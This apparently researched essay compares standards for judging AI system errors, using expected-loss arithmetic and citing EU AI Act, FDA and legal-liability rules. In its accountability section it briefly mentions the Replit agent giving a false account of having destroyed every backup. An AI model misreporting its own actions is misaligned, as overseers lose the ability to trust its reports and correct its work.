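Some of an AI system's errors get through even careful review, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. People who disagree about this often apply different standards, and a system can easily meet one while failing another.

### As good as a professional, or better than nothing

A common standard is that an AI system should do no worse than the professional it assists or replaces. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving applied a version of this standard in 2017, writing that licensing such cars was justified only if they promised to reduce harm compared with human drivers. Waymo defends its taxis with a similar comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration is considering a medical version. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposal to evaluate medical AI somewhat as the profession evaluates doctors,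 with tests of competence, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation.

But AI systems and people make different errors, so an equal number of errors may not mean equal harm. A doctor who can recognize a stroke can almost certainly also tell when an asthma attack is getting worse, so a medical license is evidence of competence on cases that weren't on the exam. ChatGPT Health handled every stroke correctly but repeatedly advised the asthma patient to wait. Supporters of the standard can reply that the comparison should cover the harm from errors, not just their number, and should use the same cases for AI systems and people. That is a good reply where someone has collected the data, but most audits of AI scribes didn't count the mistakes clinicians make in their own notes.

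Under a more lenient standard, an AI system only has to be better than what people would otherwise get, which may be nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) relies on this comparison when it warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and mentions the benefits for underserved communities. The NOHARM benchmark gives this standard some support because an empty answer did worse than every AI system tested.

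A product also reaches people who have a better alternative. Suppose a health chatbot tells 80% of people with emergencies to go to the hospital, and everyone follows its advice. If 300 of 1,000 such people would otherwise have stayed at home, the chatbot sends 240 of them to the hospital but keeps 140 of the other 700 at home, so 100 more people go overall. If only 100 of the 1,000 would have stayed at home, it sends 80 of them but keeps 180 of the other 900 at home, so 100 fewer people go.

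A defender could answer that the company should find out what its users would have done without the chatbot, and that banning it won't give anyone a doctor. This is a good reason to allow an imperfect product where care is scarce, but it doesn't justify offering the same product to everyone or accepting the same failure rate once something better is available.

### A ceiling on disasters

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic faults separately from smaller ones. The FAA's ceiling of about one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, even if the aircraft has few minor faults and otherwise performs well.

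A fixed ceiling on failures can lead to more deaths because it doesn't account for the alternative. If human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and an automated fleet replacing them would kill 10, a ceiling of five deaths a year would keep the fleet off the road, and 90 more people would die each year.

One option is to set limits on specific failures that designers can prevent, rather than on total harm. A hospital can't guarantee that a language model will never suggest a tenfold overdose, but it can use an infusion pump that caps the dose. Engineers can verify that cap, whereas no realistic amount of testing could show that the model suggests such an overdose less than once in a billion uses.

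### Someone who can answer for it

Another standard accepts an AI system only if, after a failure, people can get an explanation, contest the result and hold someone responsible. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that to protect their own interests, people need explanations of how institutions make decisions about them. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act reflects part of this idea by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output and override it.

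The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine doesn't meet this standard either. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. He argued that patients may be better off with an accurate system nobody can explain than with a less accurate one that people understand.

London's objection is strong against demanding an explanation of how a model works, but weaker against the rest of the standard. A patient whose record wrongly lists an aspirin allergy needs a way to get the record corrected and someone who has to compensate her if the error injures her, but she doesn't need to know how the scribe's language model works. Logs of a model's inputs and actions are also better evidence than its own explanation, which may be unreliable. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly reported that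 it had destroyed every backup version.

It is often unclear who should be responsible when an AI system fails. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the case as a precedent for other organizations. With medical AI, either the developer or the doctor could be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. The groups have an obvious interest in that answer, but they have a point, since a doctor can check one recommendation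 but can't run 10,000 test cases. However, only the doctor and her employer control how much time she spends checking.

### Comparing expected losses

The first two standards both require a comparison between the AI-assisted process and the existing one. The expected loss from either is:

errors × share uncaught × average cost of an uncaught error + cost of checking

The cost of checking includes fixing the errors that reviewers catch. Here is an invented example for 1,000 decisions.

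| Process | Errors | Share that review catches | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with human review | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Existing process | 50 | 30% | 35 |

If each uncaught error costs the same in both processes, the AI-assisted process loses about a third as much from uncaught errors as the existing process. If checking costs the same in both, the AI-assisted process is the better choice unless each of its uncaught errors costs more than 35/12, or about 2.9, times as much as one in the existing process.

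More expensive checking lowers that limit. Suppose each uncaught error in the existing process costs $1,000, for a total of $35,000. If each of the AI's uncaught errors costs $2,000, they total $24,000. The $11,000 difference leaves $11 per decision for extra checking, which is less than ten more minutes of a lawyer's or doctor's time would cost.

The 60% catch rate is probably the easiest number to get wrong. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught only about a third of the planted errors. If reviewers here did no better, 20 of the 30 errors would get through, and the AI would be the worse choice once its uncaught errors cost 1.75 times as much. A company that measures its AI's error rate but guesses its reviewers' catch rate can't tell which process is better.

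### What the averages miss

Two processes can have the same expected loss and still differ in ways that matter.

**Repeated errors.** Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being rejected by every one. If they all use one model that always gives the same verdict, all ten reject the same 5% of qualified applicants, though each employer's failure rate is still 5%. Human employers share some prejudices too, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one still has a reasonable chance with the next. As with Waymo's cars, one update to the shared model could fix the problem everywhere if someone notices the pattern.

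**Concentrated harm.** Suppose the 1,000 decisions in the table each concern a different person, and 100 of those people have an accent that the AI's speech recognition handles badly. If nine of the 12 uncaught errors affect them, their uncaught error rate is 9%, and everyone else's is 0.3%. If the existing process treats everyone alike, its rate is 3.5% for both groups. The AI would therefore cut total uncaught errors by two thirds but raise the rate for one person in ten from 3.5% to 9%. Using the existing process for these 100 people and the AI for the other 900 would leave an average of 6.5 uncaught errors, fewer than either process alone. But that requires knowing who is at risk, so the audit has to report results by group.

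**Rare disasters.** Now suppose that one AI decision in 100,000 causes a disaster as harmful as 10,000 ordinary errors. That adds the equivalent of 100 ordinary errors per 1,000 decisions, raising the AI's total from 12 to 112 and making it far worse than the existing process. The expected-loss formula is still correct, but a trial of 1,000 decisions would have a 99% chance of including no disasters, and so of missing the source of about 89% of the expected loss.

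### Are current systems good enough?

The argument for relying on current AI systems now is that they fail rarely and mildly enough. It has four premises.

- *Substantive failures are rare in the work the system will do.* A company can test this on a random sample of its own cases.
- *Most failures are mild.* Experts can rate severity, but they need to agree on a standard first, as the audits of AI scribes showed.
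- *Somebody catches the serious failures in time.* Planted errors and random audits can test this.
- *There are no much worse failures that testing has missed.* Ordinary testing can't establish this. Limits on what the system can do, such as a token that can't delete backups, can make the worst outcomes impossible or reversible.

All four premises have to be true of a particular system in a particular job. A company can't establish them with evidence from someone else's product, and a good average on the first premise doesn't help establish the fourth.

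The opposing argument is that AI systems fail too unpredictably to be used for consequential decisions. The Princeton researchers note that nuclear engineers often prefer a system that fails in known ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This preference makes sense even if only the number of errors matters. Suppose two systems each get 900 of 1,000 tasks right. One always fails on the same recognizable kind of task, so a company gives those 100 tasks to people, who get 5% of them wrong, leaving five errors. The other system's failures look just like its successes, so all 100 reach the customer unless a reviewer catches them. Without review, the second system would need to be 99.5% accurate to do as well.

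But the same arithmetic shows why unpredictability alone can't justify a ban. An unpredictable system that was 99.9% accurate would make only one error in 1,000 tasks, and would beat the predictable one. The argument needs three further premises:

- *The system can't tell when it is likely to fail.* This is testable, and the evidence for it is fairly good for some agents. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study could barely rank its successes above its failures.
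- *Review can't make up for that.* This is testable, but the experiments with doctors and pathologists disagree.
- *People fail more predictably.* This is testable too, but the Princeton study compared agents with one another, not with people doing the same tasks.

The Princeton researchers conclude more narrowly that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working on its own. That seems right for tasks where a person actually checks the result and an error would have serious consequences.

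### Less supervision, stricter limits

An AI system should therefore have to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. The expected-loss formula shows how much more reliable it must be. Suppose a company will tolerate one uncaught error per 1,000 tasks.

| Supervision | Share of errors caught | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 90% | 99% |
| Weak review | One third | 99.85% |
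| None | 0% | 99.9% |
| None, and an error does 100 times as much harm | 0% | 99.999% |

The starting figure is arbitrary, but the last two rows match the range that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary for agents working alone in high-stakes settings. The table also shows that weak review helps little, since a system whose reviewer catches a third of its errors needs to be almost as accurate as one with no reviewer.

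The main risk in giving supervised systems an easier standard is that a company could add a person who approves everything and present the product as an assistant. A supervisor can also make a system worse, as when Waymo's remote agent gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. The easier standard should therefore depend on how many errors the supervisor catches in practice, and how quickly.

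The general principle has broad support. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Lenz, the paper sorts these devices by how independently they act, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports considering both factors. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognize errors.

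Nobody has yet agreed on numbers. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be reasonable for frequent, mild errors, which monitoring can detect quickly, but not for rare disasters, because monitoring might not reveal the problem until someone has died.

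### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Its rule on accuracy and robustness, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this, but the article doesn't require them. The Act's explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when something goes wrong or when it is operating outside set limits.

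The Act's oversight rule requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to stop the system in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistan trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and planted errors still misled them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

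These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

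The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one had appeared by then, on quality management for AI providers. Companies still have little guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means for their products.

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision rather than replace her judgment, and it must let her review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily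 on them.

None of these conditions sets a maximum error rate, but the FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated the software. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected data, which could make some silent failures visible.

The FDA is stricter when review is less likely to work. Software for urgent decisions remains a device, because the professional probably won't have time to check it. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from familiar data, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that gives these recommendations directly to patients is also a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every product of this kind.

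The exemption depends heavily on professionals' ability to catch errors. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA cited only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias in the January 6 version of the guidance. The recent experiments with doctors provide better support for that concern. They also give reason to doubt that the chance to review a recommendation is enough for doctors to catch its errors, especially omissions.

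The August discussion paper may eventually lead to different rules, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it isn't guidance or a proposed change in policy. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

**Lawyers** are responsible for their filings, even when an AI tool makes the mistake. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task, so a more reliable tool may need less checking. But a low failure rate doesn't excuse a fake citation that reaches a judge, and the court can sanction the lawyer who signed the brief, as in *Leiske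 v. Kidd*. A client whose case suffers may still have to pursue the lawyer for compensation.

Insurers may decide who pays for the remaining failures. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general business liability policies, which cover losses such as injuries and property damage. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" AI exclusion. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that it extends to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals against claims over faulty work.

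A Verisk executive who helped write the company's AI exclusions told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might charge an extra premium for AI risks instead. Older policies may cover AI failures because they don't mention them, so a firm that relies on AI should check the wording before its next renewal. If the new policy excludes AI, the firm bears the cost of uncaught errors in the expected-loss comparison.
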